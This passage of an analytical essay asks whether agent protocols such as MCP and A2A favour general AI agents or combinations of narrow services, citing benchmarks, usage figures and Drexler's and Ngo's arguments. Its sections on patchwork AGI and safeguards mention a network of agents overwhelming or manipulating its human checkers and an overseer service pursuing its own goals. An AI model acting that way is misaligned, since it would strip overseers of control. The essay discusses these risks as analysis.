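This supports the second view, although the protocol strengthens the agent here mostly by connecting it to a browser, which reduces its need for other MCP servers. An agent with a browser can book a room on a hotel's website whether or not the hotel has an MCP server, unless the hotel blocks it. One general-purpose tool can thus stand in for hundreds of narrow services.

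General agents also help build the tools that make them more useful. Signs of AI assistance appeared in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026, and Claude Code accounted for most of the AI-assisted ones. Drexler's point about AI writing "glue code" has partly come true, and general agents are writing much of it.

Stein cautions that downloads record installations rather than calls, so a developer who installs a server and forgets about it counts as much as one who uses it all day. The estimates treat one installation as one use of every tool on the server. They leave out servers that run remotely and most of the ready-made connectors inside chatbots, the ones ordinary users are likely to encounter. Software tools make up 90% of the downloads, compared with 80% of recorded uses on Smithery, so the sample leans towards programmers. The early percentages are also based on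 small numbers, since downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

A more serious gap here is that the data don't record what kind of product installed each tool. A company might use Playwright in a narrow service that only tests online shops. The rise of general-purpose tools makes general agents more powerful, but it doesn't show how many general agents there are.

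### General agents with and without MCP tools

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, October 2025) directly tested whether MCP tools help general agents. The benchmark gave AI systems 361 tasks on a real computer, such as copying a spreadsheet column to a new sheet. In one condition, an agent could only look at the screen, click and type. In the other, it could also call MCP tools, and it chose between the two methods at every step. The benchmark included 158 tools for seven common applications, and reviewers judged that tools would make 250 of the tasks more efficient.

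With a limit of 50 steps per task, and results averaged over three runs, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

| System | Screen only | Screen and MCP tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 13.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 5.3 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | 4.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% | 3.2 |
| Agent-S2.5 (several models together) | 47.1% | 49.5% | 2.4 |
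| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 0.9 |

Every system did better with tools, and most also needed fewer steps, with o3's average falling from 44.8 to 32.1. But the gains were largest for two models that were bad at using a screen, and small for the systems that were good at it. (Qwen2.5-VL was bad at using both screens and tools.) If this pattern continues, better screen use will make MCP less important to general agents, though tools could still make them faster and cheaper.

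Some of the gain may also come from unusually good tools. Jia and colleagues had o3 write code to solve the benchmark's own tasks, turned the successful programs into 72 tools and added others from existing servers. Reviewers then removed tools that suited only one task. The team had found that tools on existing servers were often simple and overlapping, so agents would probably gain less from a random selection of public tools.

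The benchmark's best-known figure is Claude 4 Sonnet's "tool invocation rate" of 36.3%, the highest of the individual models. The rate counts only tasks that the agent completed after using a tool where one would help or avoiding tools where none would. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), a later study, instead treats it as the share of tasks on which the model used tools. On tasks where tools would help, Claude succeeded 42.4% of the time overall, and it used a tool and succeeded 35.3% of the time. About five in six of its successes on those tasks therefore involved a tool, which doesn't suggest that the model was reluctant to use them.

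Choosing among many tools was a problem. The agents normally saw only the tools relevant to the application in use. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given all 158 tools, its score under a 15-step limit fell from 20.5% to 15.5%, still about twice the 7.4% it scored with no tools. So a general agent may be able to use 200 tools in principle, but its developer needs a good way to show it the few that are relevant.

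Agents have improved a great deal since then. *ToolCUA* (2026) describes an agent trained to choose between tools and the screen. *Screenshots or Tools?* reports that it scored 46.85% on OSWorld-MCP. The agent's developers found that simply adding MCP tools to an agent trained for the screen could make it worse. By July 2026, a Qwen agent that used both the screen and a command line had reached 79.5% on OSWorld-Verified. This is a version of the underlying benchmark without MCP tools. According to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), only Claude Opus 4.8 did better among the models compared.

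The newest result shows that an agent can do much better with two ways of using a computer than with one. *CUA-Master* (2026), published in November, tested one agent on WeaveBench, a set of complex computer tasks. The agent scored 6.6 with only the screen, 11.5 with only the command line and 43.9 with both. It used the screen to inspect things and operate applications, and the command line to process files and data in bulk.

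Unlike MCP, a command line lets an agent run almost any program on a computer without a special server for each. These results are therefore strong evidence that general agents benefit from tools, but weaker evidence that they need a shared protocol to do so. None of the studies gave the same tools to a narrow product, so they can't show whether general agents or narrow products gain more.

### How widely developers use MCP

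Developers downloaded MCP's software development kits, the code libraries for building servers and clients, more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from just over 90 million a year earlier. In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), both lead maintainers of the protocol, put total downloads since launch at 5 billion, more than 4.5 billion of them in the past year. Download counts overstate the number of users because automated systems often download the same library many times.

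The supply of servers has also grown. AgentMarketIndex, which publishes *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, listed 78,140 of them on its website on 5 December 2026, nearly all from MCP's official registry. *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude alone has more than 10,000 connectors. AgentMarketIndex's ranking fits Stein's findings because Browser Use and Desktop Commander, which let agents operate a browser and a computer, are among the six most installed servers. The install counts are upper limits, since people sometimes install the same packages for reasons unrelated to MCP.

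Figures for actual calls are scarcer but more informative. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that ChatGPT users called MCP tools 98 times as often in August 2026 as in January. It gave no absolute number, and OpenAI was making connected tools easier to find during those months. *Neon's Agents Pick MCP Over the CLI* (2026) reports that calls to the database company's MCP server have grown by about 14% a week since August. At that rate, calls would increase eightfold in 16 weeks.

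### Narrow products use the same servers

Defenders of the first view have a good reply to all this, which is that a specialized agent can use an MCP server as easily as a general one can. A small firm could build an assistant that only manages appointments for dentists, and connect it to calendars, text messages and payments through servers that already exist. The firm may even benefit from the popularity of general agents. If a calendar company built its server because ChatGPT and Claude users wanted one, the dental firm can use it too, though it lacked the bargaining power to get one built itself.

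Shared protocols also help firms that sell narrow services. A firm with an excellent tool for reading children's X-rays can publish it as a server and reach customers through any host. This wouldn't steer the industry away from general agents, because the service and the agents are complements, and an agent becomes more useful when it can call the service for its customers.

The reply would be stronger if narrow hosts were gaining share, which would mean that developers were using MCP to build products that compete with general agents. Growth in calls from narrow hosts wouldn't be enough to show this. If those calls rose from 1 million to 10 million a month while calls from general agents rose from 5 million to 500 million, the narrow hosts' share would fall from 17% to 2%.

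Server owners already receive much of the necessary information. Under the July 2026 specification, every request must include the name and version of the application that sent it. The owner of a calendar server could separately count calls from ChatGPT, a coding assistant and the dentists' product. If many owners pooled such counts, researchers could see how many unrelated servers each application uses, classify the applications as narrow or general, and track their shares of calls over time. They would need to check the classification by hand, since developers choose the names and a seemingly narrow product may be a general agent under another brand.

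The published figures don't separate general agents from narrow ones. The Model Context Protocol Blog reports that Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, attributes nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries to agents. Some of those agents may be general assistants, and others may only investigate faults. Use of ChatGPT, which is clearly a general system, has grown, but there are no comparable figures for narrow products.

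Even a full count of calls would be somewhat biased towards general agents, because they tend to make several calls per request, as in the meeting example. A narrow product might earn more from a single call than an agent earns from twenty. Comparing customer spending would be fairer and would also test whether investment is likely to follow, but according to AgentMarketIndex no MCP registry publishes usage, buyers or revenue.

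## The case that combined services become a general agent

In both the case for narrow services and the case that protocols strengthen general agents, services and agents are separate products. On a third view, that distinction stops mattering once services work well together. A company that can hand any job to a network of services and get back a finished result effectively has a general agent, even if nobody set out to build one.

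### General capability in a group

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the fullest statement of this view. It defines AGI as a general-purpose system that can do any task people routinely do, and suggests that AGI may first appear in a group of AI agents, none of which has that range alone. The paper calls such a group a patchwork AGI.

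In their example, several agents produce a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, sends agent B a request to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, agent D writes and runs code to find trends, and agent A combines the results into a summary. Together they can do financial analysis, although no agent in the example can do it alone.

Their economic reasoning is close to Drexler's. The most capable model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Specialised agents could keep a small price advantage even if the best models became much cheaper. They therefore accept much of the case for narrow services, including that services can be combined cheaply and that buyers prefer specialists, but they hypothesise that the combined services become a general agent.

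A patchwork AGI needs agents with different skills or tools that can find each other and exchange work. Tomašev and colleagues therefore call protocols such as MCP and A2A a "critical enabler", and think their spread may matter as much as improvements in the agents' own skills. Handing work to an agent also has to be cheap, because expensive integration keeps the network sparse and delays general capability. If standards cut the cost to almost nothing, the network could grow faster than people build safeguards for it.

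The change could be sudden, because a better orchestrator would get more out of existing agents. A group might not need a central orchestrator if its members could hire one another directly. Some members could be people, doing physical or specialised jobs for a network that set the objectives itself.

In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. That premise has since weakened, because agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. One agent with a browser and a command line could write the financial report by itself. A single agent may therefore become fully general before any patchwork of limited agents does.

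A system can also be generally capable without being a general agent. Tomašev and colleagues compare their groups both to corporations, which can have aims distinct from those of their staff, and to financial markets, whose prices combine information that no single trader has. A market can be as capable as a corporation without pursuing any goals, so a patchwork that worked like a market would not be a general agent in the sense that worries people.

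### One job, three agents

A2A is the protocol that most directly supports such groups, because it lets one agent delegate work to another whose tools, memory and plans stay hidden. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, reduces the protocol to four objects:

- An agent card is a file, normally at a fixed address on the agent's website, that lists the agent's skills, where to reach it and how to log in.
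- A message carries text, files or structured data from one agent to another.
- A task is a unit of work with its own identifier and a state, such as "working" or "completed".
- An artifact is what the task produces, such as a document.

Suppose an office manager asks the company's AI assistant to arrange a sales meeting in Porto for 40 people, with a travel budget of €24,000. The assistant (agent A) runs on a general model. Agent B belongs to a travel agency and agent C to a hotel group. In this invented case, the job proceeds as follows:

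1. Agent A reads B's card and finds a skill called "group travel".
2. A sends B a message asking for flights and rooms for 40 people on given dates, for at most €24,000. B creates a task, and its state changes from "submitted" to "working".
3. B reads C's card and asks it for 40 rooms for two nights. This creates a second task, with its own identifier.
4. C needs approval for a deposit, so it changes the second task's state to "auth required" and explains why. B can't approve the payment, so it puts its own task with A into the same state. A asks the manager.
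5. The manager approves. The payment details should go to C through a separate channel that C controls, since every agent in the chain could read them if they travelled in the messages.
6. C completes its task and returns an artifact, the hotel's confirmation. B adds the flights and returns an itinerary to A, which informs the manager.

Some information about the goal is lost each time one service hands work to another. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* requires each message to have an identifier, the sender's role and some content. It doesn't require a field for the purpose of the work, so the receiver learns only what the sender chooses to write.

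| Participant | What it knows of the goal | Work it can ask others to stop | Range it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office manager | Why the company wants the meeting | A's | |
| Agent A | The meeting, the dates and the budget | B's | Very wide, if it also handles the manager's other jobs |
| Agent B | A trip for 40 people | C's | Travel |
| Agent C | 40 rooms for two nights | None | Hotel bookings |

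Stopping the job is harder than starting it. If the manager cancels the meeting, A can send B a cancellation request, but the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* warns that "success is not guaranteed", since the task may already have finished. The request names only one task, and C's task has a different identifier and belongs to B's dealings with C, so A normally has to rely on B to cancel it. The agents lower down can also stop the work themselves. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines a "rejected" state for an agent that decides, at the start or later, not to perform a task.

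The approval in the fourth step depends on C requesting it. If B had authority to spend the agency's money, it could have paid the deposit without contacting the manager. Ghumare notes that the "auth required" state grants no permission by itself, so an agent may not treat its own request as an approval. But A2A leaves the companies to decide which actions need approval.

*A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their cloud services, and the business software companies ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP use it to connect work across their products. The project also reports use in supply chains, finance and mobile platforms. This shows wide support among suppliers, but not how often agents delegate work to other agents or how long the chains of delegation get. Chain length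 matters because a network in which nearly every chain has only two members is far from a patchwork AGI.

### Is the orchestrator the general agent?

In the Porto job, only A has information about the purpose of the whole job. B and C are narrow services, and the system's generality comes from A. Calling the combination a distributed agent would add little, because A would still be a general agent if the manager connected it to a different travel agency.

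The orchestrator doesn't have to be general. *Position* (Sharma, de Vos and colleagues, 2026), a paper calling for minimal standards for agents, describes a travel agent that checks dates with a calendar agent, pays through a payment agent and follows company rules supplied by a policy agent, without human intervention. The combined system still only arranges travel. A company could have one such orchestrator for travel, another for invoices and a third for hiring, with employees choosing among them. This would be much like Drexler's world of services.

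The difficulty comes with jobs that nobody planned for. An agent card describes skills through names, descriptions, keywords and examples, with no shared definition of what any of them means. As Ghumare notes, a developer therefore has to either write a routing table, which lists the agent to use for each kind of job, or let a model pick the agent. A model can handle kinds of job that a routing table's programmer didn't list, and the more kinds it handles, the more it resembles a general agent. A2A also has no standard registry of agents, so somebody has to build a catalogue or decide which one to search.

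Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised the same problem in *Comments on CAIS*, which he wrote after several months of conversations with Drexler. He argues that combining modules to do new tasks well requires a broad understanding of the world. An "overseer" service trained to combine modules this way would probably also need to follow complex plans for as long as they took. It would then lack the short time limits that make a translator or an image classifier safe, and if it had its own goals, it could use the other services to pursue them.

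In Ngo's summary of the objection, powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks also don't divide neatly. While writing about Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it constantly, and saw no obvious way to split that work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. Letting the modules learn their own roles might help, but people would no longer know what each one did. Ngo points out that if such modules count as services, so does each lobe of a human brain.

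Ngo's other route to a general agent doesn't require a clever overseer. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI service's strategic advice or on another's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep the executive. It may combine the services into one system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

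Other critics have asked why someone wouldn't deliberately assemble a general agent once the services were good enough. Drexler himself expects people to try unless someone stops them.

### Drexler's answer

Drexler agrees that the services together have general capability but denies that they must act as one agent. In Ngo's summary of the argument, theorists can show that a rational agent behaves as if it were maximising some measure of value, but the proof doesn't extend to a system of rational agents. Such a system can contain members that compete with or criticise each other.

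A standard example from voting theory shows that his logic is right. Suppose three planning services rank possible cities for the meeting, and the company prefers whichever city the majority ranks higher in each pair.

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Porto | Lisbon | Madrid |
| Travel time | Lisbon | Madrid | Porto |
| Staff preference | Madrid | Porto | Lisbon |

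Two of the three services rank Porto above Lisbon, two rank Lisbon above Madrid, and two rank Madrid above Porto. Each service's ranking is consistent, but the group has no best city, so it can't be maximising anything.

This proves only that a group of services need not be an agent. A company won't keep paying for a planner that keeps cycling through the same options. It will add a rule for breaking ties or give one service the final decision, and either change makes the group more consistent. Commercial pressure could turn a loose collection of services into something more like an agent, even if nobody wants that.

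Internal disagreement is also a weak safeguard because it may not stop a system from producing a single plan. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of groups thinking together, not from better individual brains, and that AI continues this pattern. It cites research on the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which simulate something like a discussion among several participants as they solve a problem. If so, one model can contain a debate and still produce one plan, and the same could be true of a network whose members criticise each other.

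Drexler's case is strongest on the design of the overseer. Ngo expected him to say that the overseer could itself be built from bounded services. For example, one service could propose plans and another estimate their costs, while a person chooses among them. They would then disagree about whether that arrangement could compete with a single model that does all three. Ngo accepts that a superintelligent system of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent, but doubts that companies would stop at services.

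### SingularityNET

At least one project deliberately tried to create general AI through a marketplace. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the robot designer David Hanson launched SingularityNET in 2017. It was meant to be an open market on the Ethereum blockchain where developers could sell AI services and customers could combine them. Bitcoin Magazine's *Creating a Blockchain-Based Network of Interoperable Artificial Intelligences* reported that the company was developing interoperability standards to help services find each other and work together. The draft white paper described AI agents exchanging and subcontracting work.

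This design was close to what supporters of narrow services want from a protocol, but Goertzel told the magazine that he intended a platform "in which an AGI can emerge from the combination" of many people and programs. A co-founder, Simone Giacomelli, described existing AI as fragmented and narrowly trained, and saw the network as the way to make it work together.

The plan included AI-DSL, a common language for describing services. According to Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), AI processes would use it to share their properties with each other and arrange transactions and cooperation "on the fly without human intervention". A2A's agent cards do part of this job, but in ordinary prose that a model has to interpret.

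The marketplace has not turned into a general agent, and Goertzel never relied on it alone. In 2017 he said that the network didn't remove the need for basic research on reasoning, learning and memory. According to a November 2025 report in IT Brief UK, SingularityNET built its Hyperon framework specifically for developing AGI. SingularityNET joined Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol in an alliance in June 2024, and Forkast reports that integrating their technology was far harder than the original white papers suggested.

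The project is therefore poor evidence on whether general agency can emerge from a market, because its planned market never reached the scale or ease of connection that the hypothesis requires. It is better evidence that the same standard can attract both people who hope to avoid AGI and people who hope to create it.

### Safeguards that make cooperation costlier

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: rules for the market in which agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and outside regulation. They want several layers because any one may fail.

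The market rules matter most for protocols. Each agent would have a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner and would register a role, such as "data analyst", that determined which services it could call. Firewalls would divide the market, so an agent that runs code couldn't directly call one that holds data. A tamper-proof log would record transactions. If activity rose suspiciously fast, automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop it. Agents might also pay a small tax on each interaction and deposit money they would lose if they behaved maliciously or negligently.

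Many of these rules make services harder to combine, and the case for narrow services depends on combining them easily. But the patchwork hypothesis implies that the risk grows as combining them gets easier. A designer who accepts both arguments has to make it easy enough for services to compete and hard enough to prevent an uncontrolled network, which may not be possible.

Human approval has limits too. If an agent delegates to five agents, each of them to five more, and each of those to another five, one request produces 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 handovers. A person who spent a minute checking each would need more than two and a half hours. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a capable network might overwhelm or manipulate its human checkers, and that safer agents could lose business because safety checks make them slower and more expensive. They suggest certificates that would let safe agents charge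 more.

They also see an advantage in groups of agents, because overseers can observe and regulate transactions between them, whereas the thinking inside a single AGI may be opaque. This partly supports Drexler, but such regulation requires somebody with the power to exclude agents from the market. A2A by itself doesn't give anyone that power, because anyone can publish a card on their own website. The card may carry a digital signature showing that nobody has altered it, but as Ghumare explains, the client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind it.

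### Telling a market from a distributed agent

Tomašev and colleagues would look for a patchwork AGI by tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how fast new combinations produce new abilities, and whether some agents form stable, closely connected clusters. A network would qualify if it routinely did things no member could do alone, across enough kinds of task to count as general.

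These are good signs of general capability, but a thriving market would also show them without being an agent. In the construction industry, for example, builders, timber merchants and electricians together produce houses that none of them could build alone, and they often work with the same partners for years.

A better test of agency is to disrupt a plan halfway through and see who or what fixes it. Suppose the hotel in Porto closes a week before the meeting. Researchers first check whether the system recovers without the manager's help, then repeat the trial with A replaced by a simple program that only forwards messages.

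| Result | What the system is |
|---|---|
| The manager has to make a new plan | A set of services |
| The system recovers with A, but not with the forwarding program | A general agent that uses services |
| The system recovers in both trials | Possibly a distributed agent |

In the last case, B might be doing the planning, so the researchers would have to replace each of the other agents in turn. If the meeting still went ahead whichever agent they replaced, the ability to pursue the goal would belong to the network. They would then need to repeat the trials with unrelated jobs, such as recruiting an engineer or settling an insurance claim, because a network that could only handle disrupted business trips would not be general.

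Ordinary markets also adjust without a plan. When frost destroys part of a coffee crop, the price rises and buyers switch to other suppliers, but some customers go without. A distributed agent would keep restoring the result one customer asked for, even when its members had to change their plans to do so.

A company could run these trials on its own agents now, but on the open network researchers would need records from every firm in a chain. A2A would help because it gives each task an identifier and can group related tasks. However, according to Ghumare, a request may pass through several agents, gateways and MCP servers, with separate monitoring at each layer.

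## Whether combined narrow services can match one general model

A protocol's power to steer the industry depends above all on whether combined services can do most of the work customers pay AI to do. If a single general agent does a job better for the same money, few companies will combine narrow services to do it, however easily the services connect. Drexler conceded in 2023 that language models had weakened his case against putting broad abilities into one system, and the models have improved a great deal since.

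### Christensen and Sutton

In *The Innovator's Solution* (2003), Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School and Michael Raynor argued that the winning design depends on whether products are good enough for their customers yet. While they fall short, the best product usually comes from a company that designs all the parts together so that each suits the others. A standard interface sacrifices some performance, because it fixes how the parts connect before anyone knows the best way to connect them. Once products do more than most customers need, buyers care more about price and convenience, and companies that make single parts to a common standard win. For example, IBM designed nearly everything in its mainframes, but PC makers later bought processors from Intel and software from Microsoft.

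On this theory, a protocol would help narrow services most in work that AI already does better than necessary, such as extracting totals from invoices, and least in work at the limit of what AI can do.

Christensen also thought modular products needed interfaces that both sides could specify and parts whose behaviour they could measure and predict. Converting a file meets those conditions, but advising a company on a merger probably doesn't. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar limit. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but they have trouble working as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

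The theory has failed before. Christensen predicted in 2007 that the iPhone would not succeed, but Apple has made huge profits from an integrated design ever since. A modular system also doesn't have to be made of narrow services. A customer who no longer needs the best general model may switch to a cheaper general model.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a different prediction in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He found that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power, mainly search and learning, had repeatedly overtaken methods that relied on researchers' own knowledge of a field. This happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

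Sutton's lesson is about methods, though, and a general method can produce a narrow system. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with the same algorithm, but each trained network played only one game. The lesson therefore counts against a translation service built on handwritten grammar rules, but not against one that learned from billions of sentences. It supports general models only if we also assume that learning many tasks together improves performance on each.

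That assumption has held up well for text, code and mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, both built for mathematics, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, general reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold.

### Eight steps and seven handovers

Suppose an insurance claim takes eight steps, from reading the form to drafting the payment letter, and a different narrow service performs each one. Every service succeeds 98% of the time, and each of the seven handovers between them succeeds 99% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole chain succeeds with probability

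0.98⁸ × 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.851 × 0.932 ≈ 0.793

A general agent has no handovers, so if it succeeds at each step with probability *p*, it completes the claim with probability *p*⁸. This equals the specialists' combined rate of 0.793 when *p* is about 97.1%. An agent that succeeds at each step 97.5% of the time would complete more claims than the specialists, despite being worse than the specialist at every step.

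A better protocol would help the chain, but even perfect handovers would raise its success rate only to 85.1%. If the protocol cut handover failures from 1% to 0.1%, the chain would succeed 84.5% of the time, and the general agent would need a success rate of about 97.9% per step to match it. A protocol can prevent mismatched formats and misdirected requests much more easily than it can restore a fact that the sender left out.

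Buyers also care about price. Suppose each narrow service charges 5 cents and each handover costs 1 cent, while the general agent charges 15 cents per step and is 99% reliable at each.

| | Chain of services | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 79.3% | 92.3% |
| Cost per attempt | $0.47 | $1.20 |
| Cost per successful claim, if failures are obvious and harmless | $0.59 | $1.30 |
| Cost per completed claim, if a person repairs each failure for $10 | $2.54 | $1.97 |

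When the company can spot a failure at once and try again, the chain costs less than half as much as the general agent. When a person has to repair the damage, the general agent is cheaper. The two cost the same when each failure costs about $5.60. So a chain can be worth buying even if it is clearly less reliable, as long as its failures cost little.

If a perfect, free check follows each step and handover and allows one retry, the chain's success rate rises to 99.6% and the general agent's to 99.9%. The chain then costs less than half as much as the general agent, even when each repair costs $10. Few kinds of work have a check like that, though computer-checked mathematics comes close.

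### How much of an agent's work small models could do

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) makes an economic case for narrower models. The paper counts a language model as small if it can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to be practical for one user. In 2025, that included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

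They mainly argue that an agent uses very little of its model's range. Developers write long instructions to restrict a general model to a narrow task, such as producing the same kind of database query thousands of times a day. A small model trained on that one format should make fewer formatting mistakes. It would also be cheaper, since serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Some small models had already caught up in particular skills. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B, for example, was better at calling tools than the much more general GPT-4o.

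A developer could gradually move an agent's requests from a general model to small ones. The developer can collect the requests from the agent's records, then use software to remove private data and group similar requests. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough to adapt a small model to one group. The developer then sends that group's requests to the small model and repeats the process.

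Belcak and colleagues estimated that small models could reliably take over about 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company; about 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows; and about 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. They based these estimates on how the agents work rather than on tests with the models replaced.

Even if the estimates are right, they don't imply that suppliers of narrow models would earn most of the money. Suppose an agent costs $100 a day to run on a large model, all its calls are equally long, and 60% of them move to a narrow model that costs a twentieth as much. The daily bill falls to $43, of which $40 goes to the large model's supplier and $3 to the narrow model's. The large model's supplier loses 60% of its revenue from this customer, which might discourage investment in general models. But if the customer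 responds to the lower cost by running three times as many agents, that supplier earns $120 a day, more than before.

The calls that would stay with the large model are the ones that make an agent general. In MetaGPT they include adaptive planning and debugging, and in Cradle, dealing with unexpected changes on the screen. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, proposes a similar division, with small models as the default and large ones for the hardest cases. Belcak and colleagues also describe a design in which ordinary code controls the work and every model is a small specialist, which is the only one of these designs that would not need a general model.

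They also consider the objection that a large model usually beats a small one of the same generation, even on narrow tasks. They reply that developers can adapt the small model to the task, give it an architecture suited to its size and let it reason for longer, since its reasoning takes little compute.

The other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that a company serving one large model can keep its chips busy with requests from all its users, while a specialist model may sit idle. If a small model costs a twentieth as much to run but its chips are busy only a twentieth of the time, it has no cost advantage over a large model whose chips are always busy. Belcak and colleagues consider this question unsettled and accept that the answer will vary from case to case.

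They also concede that a world built on small models may be as possible as one built on large models, with large models ahead because the industry invested in them first. If so, a standard might make a real difference, because small models would have no inherent disadvantage to overcome. But the small models they propose learn from one agent's records and work inside that agent, so its developer could switch to them without buying a service from anyone else, and wouldn't need a shared protocol.

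### Teams of agents against one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of agent team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Agents in an independent team worked separately, and the system joined their answers without checking them. A centralised team had an orchestrator, while agents in a decentralised team debated with one another. A hybrid team had an orchestrator, but its members could also communicate directly. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. The study tested 260 configurations across six benchmarks.

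| Benchmark | One agent | Best kind of team | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

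The scores are averages over all the models, and the changes are relative to a single agent. Across all the benchmarks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%, so teams made almost no difference overall. The third column also somewhat overstates how well teams do, because the best kind of team was chosen after the results were known.

The financial tasks suited teams because the tasks had largely separate parts. One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the material and crafting it. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting.

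Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to a "coordination tax". A single agent keeps everything it has seen in one memory, while a team has to compress that knowledge into messages, which lose information and use up the budget. Centralised teams took an average of 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for one agent. Their one clear advantage was that an orchestrator caught many omissions. Failures to use something the system had already established fell to 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents.

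Using a team of agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. This was the study's most robust finding, although the exact threshold is uncertain. The software and command-line benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, and the statistical model behind the threshold explained only about 37% of the variation in performance on data it hadn't seen.

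Kim and colleagues compared success rates on a constant budget, whereas Christensen's modular firms win by being cheaper once quality is high enough. The threshold therefore may not contradict Christensen, even though teams helped most where a single agent was still bad at the job. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. As agents improve, a single agent will pass the 45% mark on more jobs, and teams will have to be cheaper or faster to be worth using.

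The study can't settle whether specialists can match a general agent, because its teams mostly consisted of copies of one general model with different role instructions. These teams had the drawbacks of dividing work without the benefits of specialized training. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that earlier studies attribute the limits on adding agents to redundant output and limited diversity, as well as coordination overhead. Real specialists might avoid the first two problems.

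Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams that mixed different models on the web research tasks. Compared with teams of only strong models, centralised mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower, while decentralised ones scored 2 points higher. These teams mixed strong and weak models, though, rather than models with different expertise. In centralised teams that combined strong and weak models from the same company, strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator, which is encouraging for people who want simple orchestrators.

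A better test would give the same jobs and budget to a current general agent and to a team of specialist services from several makers. The specialists would work through their real interfaces, so that the results included the effects of imperfect handovers. Neither side should have prepared for the jobs, since a team of specialists chosen for a known benchmark would have an unfair advantage.

### Where specialised systems still lead

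Specialised systems have their clearest lead in tasks that involve little language. A chess engine on a laptop can beat any language model that plays unaided. AlphaFold predicts protein structures far better than a chatbot can, and specialised weather models learn from decades of atmospheric measurements. But even some of these systems have become more general. AlphaFold 3 dropped some of AlphaFold 2's components and can handle DNA and drug-like molecules as well as proteins.

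Some narrow products also have a legal advantage. US regulators clear medical software for a stated use, so a program that reads X-rays may have a clearance that a general model lacks, even if both are equally accurate.

General agents can call all these systems as tools, so a combination of narrow services would compete with an agent only if the combination could also do the rest of the job, including the planning.

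### The teams that formalised large proofs

Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. The best-documented formalisation project of 2026 didn't use a team of specialist systems, with one for algebra and another for geometry. We might expect such a team to do well, because large proofs break down into thousands of smaller statements.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents, all running the same general-purpose research model, finished it in 11 days, with a researcher occasionally suggesting priorities. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean code and used about six billion output tokens, the units in which models produce text.

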